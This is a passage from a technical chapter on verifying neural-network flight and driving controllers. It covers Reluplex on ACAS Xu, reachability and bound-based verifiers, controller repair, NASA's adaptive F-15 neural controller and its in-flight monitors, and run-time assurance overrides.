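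Each network has the same dimensions as the one that would take at least 31 staff-years to review under the Software Engineering Institute's formula. Katz and colleagues think people cannot reason by hand about large networks, whose structure makes them "incomprehensible to humans". They also consider simulation inadequate. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the points tested.

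### Why exact verification is hard

The units in these networks are *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, the usual name for units that output zero unless their total input z is positive:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit that is on passes its total through unchanged. If an engineer knew which units were on and which were off, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, and the engineer could use a standard method called linear programming to check quickly whether any input broke a given rule. But 300 units have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

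Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but that a method guaranteed to find counterexamples quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, someone must set a list of variables to true (1) or false (0) so that every clause is satisfied, where a clause might be "a or b or not c". One ReLU can test this clause:

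1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses, so its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical networks can be much easier, partly because many on-off patterns never occur. Consider a network with two units,

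y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), where x lies between −1 and 1.

The simplest way to bound y is to bound each unit separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide, because its upper end combines the first unit's largest value, which occurs at x = 1, with a second-unit value of 0, which occurs only when x is zero or less.

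The analyst can do better by splitting the range at x = 0. The first unit is never off in the range, so it always equals x + 1.

- If x is between −1 and 0, the second unit is off, so y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, both units are on, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1. In the second case, splitting helps only because the analyst keeps the formula x + 1 instead of replacing it with the interval from 1 to 2, which lets the two x terms cancel. With intervals alone, the bound for that half would still have been 0 to 2. Modern verification tools bound the output as tightly as they can and, where the bound is inconclusive, split the problem into cases and try again.

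### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for linear programming to search for an input that breaks the rule. It treats the total entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent, and then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and the other with it off, only after repairing that unit five times. After each step it also tightens the limits on the variables, which often shows that other units can only be on or only be off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to leave none undecided.

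They first compared it with five existing solvers on eight easy problems, allowing up to four hours for each. Two of the solvers solved none and the best solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then tested ten properties that one would want a collision-avoidance system to have:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Held for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
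| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 hours |
| 4. The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Held | 3.5 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
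| 6. If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided | Timed out |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advisory changes from "weak right" to "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
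| 10. If the intruder is far away, a second network also advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 hours |

The completed runs took about ten days of computing in total. For the third property, Reluplex averaged about 1,200 splits per network, far fewer than 2^300.

The two failures had different causes. For the eighth property, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The second property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their last advisory, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The proof tool worked correctly, but the specification included a requirement that the system did not need. Whether the requirement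 was needed was a question of validation, which only people who knew what the drone was supposed to do could settle.

Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee correct results.

### Correct advisories and unsafe encounters

The third property concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder flying toward it at 960 or more. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or faster, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. Reluplex proved that the networks give a sensible advisory in this situation, but if the two aircraft are at the same altitude, no advisory can keep them from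 passing well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

All ten properties are *open-loop*, meaning that each concerns a network's output for one set of inputs. But the drone's safety depends on the closed loop, so a proof of safety has to include the motion of both aircraft.

Reachability analysis is the usual way to prove that a system stays safe over a number of steps. The analyst works forward from the permitted starting states, calculating the set of possible states at each step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. Exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so the analyst uses simpler, larger sets that contain them. The excess becomes part of the next starting set and can grow at every step.

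For example, suppose that a drone is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of a corridor, and that its controller moves it by −x/2 each second, where x is its position relative to the centre. After ten seconds the drone is within a millimetre of the centre. But if the analyst treats the position (between −1 and 1) and the correction (between −0.5 and 0.5) as unrelated, the new position could be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. The calculated range grows by half at every step and reaches 58 metres to either side after ten. It always includes every position the drone could reach, but it is too wide to show that the drone stays in the corridor. Writing the new position as x − x/2 = x/2 gives the correct range here, but with nonlinear equations of motion and networks of several hundred units, the terms cancel only partly.

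### A search backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoided this growth in two ways. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so that each network could receive only a limited number of different inputs. They also worked backwards from collisions, as follows:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small sets of states. The first attempt used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets.
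2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone was following a particular advisory.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in this earlier set, and discard those in which they would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can end in that collision. If the chain goes back to a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, the rounded system has a route from a permitted start to a collision.
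5. Replay the encounter from that start with the original networks and no rounding.

The assumptions favored the networks. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone obeyed each advisory exactly and immediately. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and it found collisions for the original networks too.

In one case, the networks order a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder is catching up from behind and the drone is already moving away from its path, but the networks order a turn that takes the drone back into it. In a third, a 159-second encounter, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just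 as the intruder passes directly behind the drone and the number for its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is a strong candidate for the cause of the collision. If they are right, the fault lies partly in how the designers encoded a direction as a number. The verification tool gave people a specific failure to investigate, though it did not explain the network.

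Random simulation would have found the common failures but missed the unusual ones. In level flight, random encounters produced an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million. When the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically, they collided in only about one encounter in 21 million. The fastest drone to collide in 150 million of these simulations was flying at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

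A defender of the system could reply that it was meant to reduce the risk of collision, not eliminate it. In an earlier evaluation with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 10,000. Developers usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, and a system can do well on this measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, such as the one caused by the turn back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran analysed the networks rather than the original table, so some of the faults, such as the limited range, may have come from the table. The networks were also an early prototype, and a finished ACAS Xu may not behave the same way.

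Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system has no collisions from any permitted start if the drone's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But few drones can reach these speeds, which are about 680 to 820 miles per hour. Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the whole danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass dangerously close between checks. Bak and Tran say they could close this gap by enlarging the sets.

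The proof applies to the system with rounding, not to the original networks, but a manufacturer could install the rounded version. That version would behave like a large lookup table, which might make it easier to certify, though it would usually perform slightly worse. Because the method only runs the network and doesn't examine its internals, it works for networks of any size or design, provided they have few inputs.

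### Straight-line bounds and proofs of stability

Newer tools analyse the network directly but have become much faster. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how one of the leading tools works. Where a ReLU could be either on or off, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines. In the two-unit example, ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1 lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1. Since y = x + 1 − ReLU(x), this gives

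(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

The left side is never less than 0. With α = 0 the right side can be as large as 2, but with α = 1 it is always 1. By choosing the right slope, the tool finds the true range of 0 to 1 without splitting the problem.

For a full network, the tool starts at the output and replaces each layer with its straight-line bounds until it reaches the input. This takes about as long as one backward pass in ordinary training. If the result is inconclusive, the tool divides the range of inputs into smaller pieces, where the lines fit more closely, and tries again. This is called *branch-and-bound*. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool also searches for counterexamples, then reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that time ran out.

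The same tool can prove that a closed loop is stable. As with the small decision tree that balances a pole, the proof uses an energy-like Lyapunov function V, but here V may itself be a neural network. If x is the current state and g(x) is the next one, the tool checks every x in a box around the target. For each x, one of two things must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state is outside the region that the proof is about, or
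- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still inside the box.

If the check succeeds, any state in the box with V below ρ leads to another such state, and V falls by at least a fraction κ each step. With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. For the drone in the corridor, V = x² works, because halving x divides V by four.

This avoids the growing sets of reachability analysis, since the tool checks only one step but the conclusion holds indefinitely. The proof doesn't require understanding why the controller makes V fall, but it does require finding a suitable V. A failed check doesn't show that the system is unstable, because a different V might have worked. Researchers therefore often train V and the controller together, adding any counterexamples the verifier finds to the training data.

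### How large a system the tools can handle

An annual competition provides standard problems for closed-loop verification. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tried their own tool, CLIPPER, and five others on 12 problems from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER applies straight-line bounds and branch-and-bound to the network and the equations of motion together, so that terms can cancel across several time steps. These are its results for eight of the problems:

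| System | State variables | Layers × units | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | Proved | 0.5 s |
| Controlling a body's orientation | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | Proved | 3.5 s |
| Steadying a cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 s | Proved | 0.7 s |
| Driving a simple car to a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | Proved | 79 s |
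| Steering a robot around an obstacle | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | Proved | 865 s |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 units | 2 s | Sets calculated, but the specification is false | 15 s |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | Inconclusive | – |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | Inconclusive | – |

The largest systems that CLIPPER proved safe had six state variables, and the longest proofs covered 50 control steps. None of the six tools could solve the quadrotor or the spacecraft. Still, progress has been quick. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the simple car, while two older tools that also split problems into cases took about 66 minutes and four and a half hours. CORA, a different kind of tool, took 13 seconds but failed on the aeroplane and the orientation problem.

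Most of the uncertainty came from the equations of motion, not the networks. In the simple-car problem, only 7 of the 500 units could be either on or off at the start of the analysis. CLIPPER can split a problem by fixing a unit or by dividing the range of states, but it never fixed a unit in any of the 12 problems. The huge number of on-off patterns, which looked like the central difficulty in 2017, hardly mattered for these small controllers.

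The narrow range of starting conditions matters more. In the simple-car problem, each position coordinate varies by only 0.05, and the heading and speed by 0.01. Covering a 10 × 10 area at one heading and speed would take 40,000 boxes of this size, or about 37 days of computing if each took 79 seconds. Covering every heading as well would take more than 60 years. Many computers could share the work, and larger boxes might succeed in some places, but a proof for one small box covers very few of the situations in which people might drive the car. The tools also analysed simplified versions of the problems in which time advances in steps, so the proofs do not cover the continuous motion between steps.

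Makers can therefore meet the weak requirement for a small controller if they have an accurate model of the system's motion and can write down what counts as failure. For such a system, a proof can rule out failures that would take billions of hours of testing to exclude. But it can't rule out that an intruder will turn when the model has it flying straight. For the complete aircraft, someone still has to estimate from experience or testing how often the assumptions will be false.

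### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, engineers usually retrain the network, as the developers planned to do after the eighth property failed. But retraining changes the whole controller and may introduce new faults. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the failed proof to decide exactly what to change.

Suppose a car is 5 metres from a wall and travelling at 3 metres per second. Each second, before moving, it can brake to reduce its speed by 1 metre per second. The trained controller brakes only when the wall is 2 metres away or less, so the car doesn't brake at 5 metres and moves to 2 metres. It brakes there, but its speed is still 2 metres per second, so it hits the wall. Changing the controller's action at 2 metres cannot help because the car is already braking.

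The repair method, ReachECO, goes back one step and looks for a different action that lets the car continue safely. If the car brakes at 5 metres, it reaches the 3-metre mark at 2 metres per second. The original controller would not brake there, and the car would still hit the wall two steps later. The repair must therefore also make the car brake at 3 metres. The car then reaches the 2-metre mark at 1 metre per second, and the original controller stops it there. The repair changes the controller's action in only these two situations.

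ReachECO does this for sets of states instead of single ones. If no safe action exists at one step, it goes back another step and requires a safe continuation one step longer. Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same situation, so the method has to find a combination that satisfies all of them. It then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step the changes affect.

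Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes, though possibly without an answer, and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. They repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car moving in two dimensions. However, the method requires a controller that divides its inputs into a finite number of cells and gives one action for each. They used a kind of network that can be trained but that engineers can also write out exactly as a digital circuit, so they can patch one cell without changing the rest. In an ordinary network, each weight affects the output for many inputs, so engineers cannot make such a local patch.

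### The objection about cameras

All of these proofs start from measurements with a clear meaning, such as distance or speed. A rule like "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, turn" is easy to write in those terms. For a network that receives camera images, the corresponding rule would be "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake". Nobody can state which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, so a verifier has no specification to check, even if it can handle the network's size.

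One reply is to prove a property that does not mention pedestrians. Katz and colleagues checked for *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not change the advisory. For three of five arbitrarily chosen inputs, they proved that no change within the largest limit they tried could alter the advisory. An image network could be checked in the same way. If it brakes for a particular picture, it should also brake when each pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. But the proof applies only to pictures very close to the chosen one, and someone must already have decided that braking was right for it. The proof would not cover the picture after a pedestrian took one step to the left, because many pixels would change by a large amount. Katz and colleagues could prove robustness for all inputs at once only for small networks.

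Engineers can also analyse steering separately from vision, treating the vision system's mistakes as a disturbance with a known limit. Li and colleagues show how to extend the stability check to disturbances. If an error can add at most ν to V in one step, while the controller removes at least a fraction κ of V, then a system that starts with V below ρ will stay there as long as ν/κ is no greater than ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, for example, ρ can be any value of at least 0.2. This guarantees the steering only if the vision system's errors stay within the limit, which has to be shown separately. That is the hard part, because a vision network can miss a pedestrian entirely, a much larger error than misjudging the distance by a few centimetres. A verified monitor that takes over in an emergency has the same problem if it relies on the same camera.

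The most ambitious reply replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system from earlier research that works this way. The generator takes the true distance to a stopped obstacle and four numbers that vary the picture slightly, and produces an image the camera might see. The braking network receives this image and the car's speed. A verifier can treat the two networks as a single network whose inputs are the distance, the speed and the four numbers. The specification can then simply require the car to stop before the distance reaches zero.

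The earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. After 374 hours of computing on graphics processors, 3,868 cells remained in which they had neither found a collision nor proved safety. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe and left 2,752 undecided. That is more than a quarter of all the cells, in a problem with only one car approaching a single stationary obstacle. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce by varying four numbers. A real camera also encounters low sun, dirt on the lens and obstacles that were not in the generator's training data, and no one has specified how far its images may differ from the generated ones.

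## NASA's neural flight controller and the use of a checked override

A proof about a neural network holds only while the network's weights stay the same. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme deliberately let them change. In flights that began in 2006, small networks kept learning while they helped control a modified F-15 fighter. Nobody could check in advance every set of weights they might learn, so NASA relied on simpler software that could disconnect the networks and return the aircraft to its conventional controls.

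### Why let a controller learn in flight

An aircraft responds differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes. Designers usually handle this with *gain scheduling*. For each flight condition, they work out a set of gains, the numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and the flight computer looks up the right set in a table. Engineers can test every set before the aircraft enters service. But Jacklin (2008) points out in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that no table can cover every kind of damage, because an aircraft can be damaged in infinitely many ways.

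An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains as it runs. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth mentions an accident in which such a controller might have helped. In 1984 the US Air Force lost a B-1A bomber after the sweep of its wings changed without a matching transfer of fuel, which made the aircraft too unstable for its control system.

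The F-15's controller produced each command in four steps:

1. A reference model translated the pilot's stick movement into the response of an ideal aircraft.
2. A conventional control law used simplified equations of motion to calculate which movements of the control surfaces should produce that response.
3. An error-correction term reacted to any difference between the ideal response and the real one.
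4. A neural network added its own correction.

Pitch, roll and yaw each had a separate network. It multiplied its inputs b₁, b₂, … (such as the command, the accumulated error or the angle between the wings and the airflow) by weights and added up the results:

correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Eighty times a second, the program adjusted each weight at the rate

dw_i/dt = −G(e b_i + L|e|w_i).

Here e is an error signal, and G determines how fast the network learns. L limits the growth of the weights by pulling them back towards zero. If damage made the aircraft pitch too slowly, the error persisted and the weights kept changing until the network's correction compensated for the slow pitching.

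Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe two precautions. The network's weights had fixed limits, and they did not respond to errors in a *dead zone* below a set threshold. To set the threshold, the designers flew a healthy aircraft through moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and took 120% of the errors they saw.

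This learned controller was unusually easy to understand because its pitch network had only seven weights, and the designers could say what each one did. For example, one fed roll signals into the pitch command, and another changed how the controller reacted to the angle of the airflow.

### What the flight tests found

The test team simulated failures in software. The aircraft had canards, small wings in front of the main ones, which moved automatically to keep it stable. The team could change how the canards moved so that the aircraft behaved as if damage had made it less stable. The team could also freeze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then had half its usual effect on pitch and also rolled the aircraft.

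The networks worked well when the aircraft's stability was reduced. Bosworth's measurements from one severe test imply that the aircraft would have become unstable if the strength of its pitch control loop had fallen by another 18% with the networks off, compared with 44% with them on.

The results with a frozen stabilator were mixed. Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10. Pitch control generally improved, but the networks introduced a tendency toward roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep the motion going. One pilot rated fine control in roll at 7 in two of his three tests.

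Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to a single weight, which fed roll motion into the pitch command. Setting it to zero in their model made the roll response more normal but brought back some of the unwanted pitching that the weight had been suppressing. Increasing the magnitude of a weight in the roll network from 0.15 to 0.50 also restored the response, with no apparent drawback. The network had not made this change itself because, even while the aircraft was oscillating, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent excessive learning.

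In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues identified another fault. Some network inputs included the output of the error-correction term, which came from the same error that drove the learning. The corresponding weight therefore tended to grow in one direction. Commands also took 50 to 60 milliseconds to travel between the network and the flight computer, a delay that caused errors no weight could remove. The weight grew in response, the aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation created more error.

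Burken and colleagues changed the networks' inputs, shrank the dead zones and slowed the learning during abrupt manoeuvres. With the stabilator frozen, the pilots' average rating for precise formation flying worsened from 4 without a network to 5 with the original networks, but improved to 3 with the redesigned ones. The largest roll error in a comparison manoeuvre fell from about 14 degrees per second without a network to 7 with the new design. These averages come from few flights, but the redesign seems to have made a harmful addition useful.

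### Testing a controller that keeps changing

The engineers could explain the oscillation weight by weight after it happened, but they could not have predicted those weights by reading the program beforehand. The weights depended on the errors in flight, and therefore partly on the pilot. With the same program and simulated failure, the same aircraft oscillated with one pilot but not with the other.

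The pilots were learning as well as the networks. One pilot rated precise flying with a frozen stabilator at 5 on his first attempt and at 3, a better score, on a later date, without help from a network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally. This compensated for some of the damage, but it also changed the errors the networks learned from.

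The weights did not always settle, even after a long series of manoeuvres. In one of the severe stability tests, Bosworth repeated a manoeuvre in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its control loop was also growing stronger, which could eventually have made the structure vibrate. To calculate stability margins, Bosworth had to freeze the weights at their average values during the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The resulting margins describe a fixed controller that matched the real one only approximately and for a short time.

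Testing a fixed network at least examines the same function that will later control the aircraft. The F-15's network changed its weights in flight. Testers could verify the code that made those changes, but they would have needed a separate argument about every sequence of errors the code might encounter.

### What the stability proof guaranteed

The designers did have a general argument. A Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay within bounds. A simplified version with one weight shows how such a proof works. Suppose that a constant weight w* would cancel the effect of the damage, and that the error follows

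de/dt = −ke + (w − w*)b + d.

The first term is the conventional controller reducing the error, the second is the effect of having the wrong weight, and d stands for everything the network cannot correct, such as gusts. Assume that d is never larger than D. The energy-like function must include the error in the weight as well as the error in control:

V = e²/2 + (w − w*)²/(2G).

Under the learning rule above, the terms containing (w − w*)b cancel, which leaves

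dV/dt = −ke² + ed − L|e|w(w − w*) ≤ −|e|(k|e| − D − Lw*²/4).

V therefore falls whenever the error is larger than (D + Lw*²/4)/k, which is 0.55 when k = 2, D = 1, L = 0.4 and w* = 1. V also cannot rise when the weight is very far from w*, so neither the error nor the weight can grow without limit. The error can still exceed 0.55 for a time, because a wrong weight can produce new errors.

This result is reassuring because the learning rule might otherwise diverge, and it applies to every sequence of errors. But it relies on a constant w* and a known limit on d, and damage may violate both conditions. The simplified version also assumes that corrections act instantly, and it leaves out the pilot. A roll oscillation of constant size can occur even when the error is bounded, and a pilot may find it unacceptable.

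Jacklin also objects that the proof does not establish how quickly the controller learns, and a damaged aircraft may not have long. Nor does it measure how close the system is to instability. Conventional controllers, too, are proved stable only for a model, and Rushby's slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, list ways in which a particular aeroplane can differ from it, such as dents, paint and weight distribution. Stability margins allow for these small differences, but damage can create much larger ones, which are the reason for using an adaptive controller.

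### The gaps in certification

Jacklin reviewed 25 topics in DO-178B and judged six harder for adaptive systems. The six concern requirements and performance, verification plans and test cases, the overall certification plan, and development records. The code posed no special problem, since reviewers can check a learning rule like any other program.

Engineers have difficulty writing requirements for damage that nobody has specified. They also have difficulty testing whether a network has learned correctly, because several sets of weights may work equally well. If two sensors always give the same reading, for instance, the network can shift weight from one to the other without changing its output. Once a controller performs well, the errors that drive its learning become small, so it may start fitting the weights to sensor noise. Engineers can prevent this by continually disturbing the aircraft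 a little, but this makes control worse.

Simulation avoids some of the difficulties of proof, but the number of combinations to try soon becomes too large. Redundancy is also less useful for adaptive controllers. Under DO-178B, critical functions should preferably have two dissimilar implementations, but two adaptive controllers could reach the same final state by different routes, so a disagreement between them would not necessarily indicate a fault.

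In 2008, Jacklin reported that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, except those that used gain scheduling. If developers could not show that a controller was sufficiently reliable under all conditions, he thought they could either narrow what they required of it or add software to monitor it in flight.

### Disconnecting the network in time

The neural networks on NASA's F-15 ran on a research computer that had no duplicate, so a fault there could have sent a control surface to its limit and held it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the main flight computers guarded against this by monitoring a list of measurements, including acceleration, rotation rates and altitude, and disconnecting the networks if any of them left its permitted range.

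In simulation, this monitor acted too late or not at all. After a full nose-up command, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. After a full roll command, it never intervened because the sideways acceleration stayed just inside its limit.

The engineers therefore added a monitor that placed a window around the network's current command and moved the window slowly to follow it. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as necessary. If it kept moving in one direction, it reached the edge, where the monitor slowed it down and stopped the learning. If this lasted for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the monitor disconnected the network. With the monitor in place, the same simulated fault produced only about 2.3 g.

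To check the monitor, the engineers simulated demanding manoeuvres and inserted a fault at every half-second, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They required the forces on the airframe to stay below 80% of its design limit. The monitor sometimes disconnected a healthy network within moments, usually when the simulated damage was greatest. According to Bosworth, the only safety disconnections in flight came after the pilot moved the controls very aggressively.

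### Run-time assurance

The F-15's monitors are an example of run-time assurance. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general form of it, the *Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a company could use a fast but unproven sorting program as long as it checked every result and had a slow, proven program ready to redo the bad ones.

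A crash cannot be undone, so the check has to happen before any harm. The system combines an unverified controller with a monitor that measures the vehicle's state, a verified backup, and a rule for switching to the backup. This rule depends on what Yang, Islam and colleagues call the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can guarantee to keep the system safe. They identify this region with barrier certificates, which are Lyapunov-like proofs that the system cannot cross a certain boundary while the backup is in control. The monitor must hand control to the backup before the system leaves the region.

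Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s². The monitor makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and between decisions the learned controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge, the worst it can do is accelerate. The car then covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 metres before the next decision and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.2²/(2 × 5) ≈ 40.8 metres. The monitor must therefore take over if the gap is less than about 42.8 metres. In general, for speed v, acceleration a, braking b and decision interval T, it must take over when

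gap < vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

Braking from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, but the monitor has to intervene earlier because the car can speed up before the next decision. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge at 42 metres, the gap may be only 40 metres at the next decision, with the car moving at 20.2 m/s. Even if it braked then, it would hit the obstacle at almost 3 m/s. The F-15's first monitor failed in much the same way, because it intervened only at a limit and didn't account for what the aircraft would do next.

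The calculation uses only the learned controller's maximum acceleration. Even with a random number generator as the controller, the car would avoid the obstacle, although it would otherwise drive badly. Run-time assurance thus meets the weak requirement for this one property.

The standards body ASTM turned the method into guidance for unmanned aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The revised edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. Its appendices apply run-time assurance to a machine-learning autopilot, a neural adaptive flight controller and a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground.

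### What an override cannot do

The monitor depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model. On an icy road, the car might brake at only 2 m/s². A monitor that assumed 5 m/s² would take over at 42.8 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s. If the monitor always assumed ice, it would have to take over at 104 metres, even on a dry road. The car would be safer but would often brake when the learned controller could safely have continued. A monitor that could measure the road's grip could take over later on dry roads, but someone would have to verify that measurement too.

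Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous. If the monitor makes a car brake hard for a shadow, the car behind may hit it. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, makes the same point about software that rescues aircraft from loss of control. The software has to work in rare emergencies without causing new malfunctions the rest of the time.

A checked override also needs a safe backup to switch to. If a crate falls from a lorry 30 metres in front of the car, the car is already outside the recoverable region and the brakes cannot stop it in time. The F-15 could return to its conventional control law because its failures were only simulated. That law might not be able to control an aircraft with real damage.

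Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, address physical failures by designing a backup that tolerates them and adding a monitor that estimates how far the system has deviated from its model. This helps with a class of failures that engineers must still define. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, complain that existing methods for designing backups set no deadline for returning to safety and do not try to maximize the safe operating region. A smaller region makes the monitor intervene more often.

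Some harms cannot be defined as a set of unsafe states. A taxi can take its passenger to the wrong hospital without its speed, position or distance from obstacles ever looking dangerous. A monitor could catch the mistake only if it had the right destination and could tell whether the taxi was still on a sensible route.

### Recent flights

People have since served as the override in tests of much more capable learned controllers. In 2023, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let such controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over at any time, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. That record is encouraging, but nobody can calculate a recoverable region as precisely for a human backup as for a set of brakes, because the pilot has to notice the problem and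 react in time.

Spacecraft often allow more time to recover from a controller's error. In 2025, the University of Würzburg announced that a controller trained in simulation had turned the small satellite InnoCube to a chosen orientation in orbit. A satellite that points the wrong way for a few minutes will usually survive if its batteries last and its operators can still reach it to restore a conventional controller.

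## Driving networks trained end to end

Neural networks now drive cars through ordinary traffic, where nobody can list every state the car must avoid. Developers build these systems in two main ways, which differ in how much of the processing between the cameras and the wheels an engineer can check.

### What a single network removes

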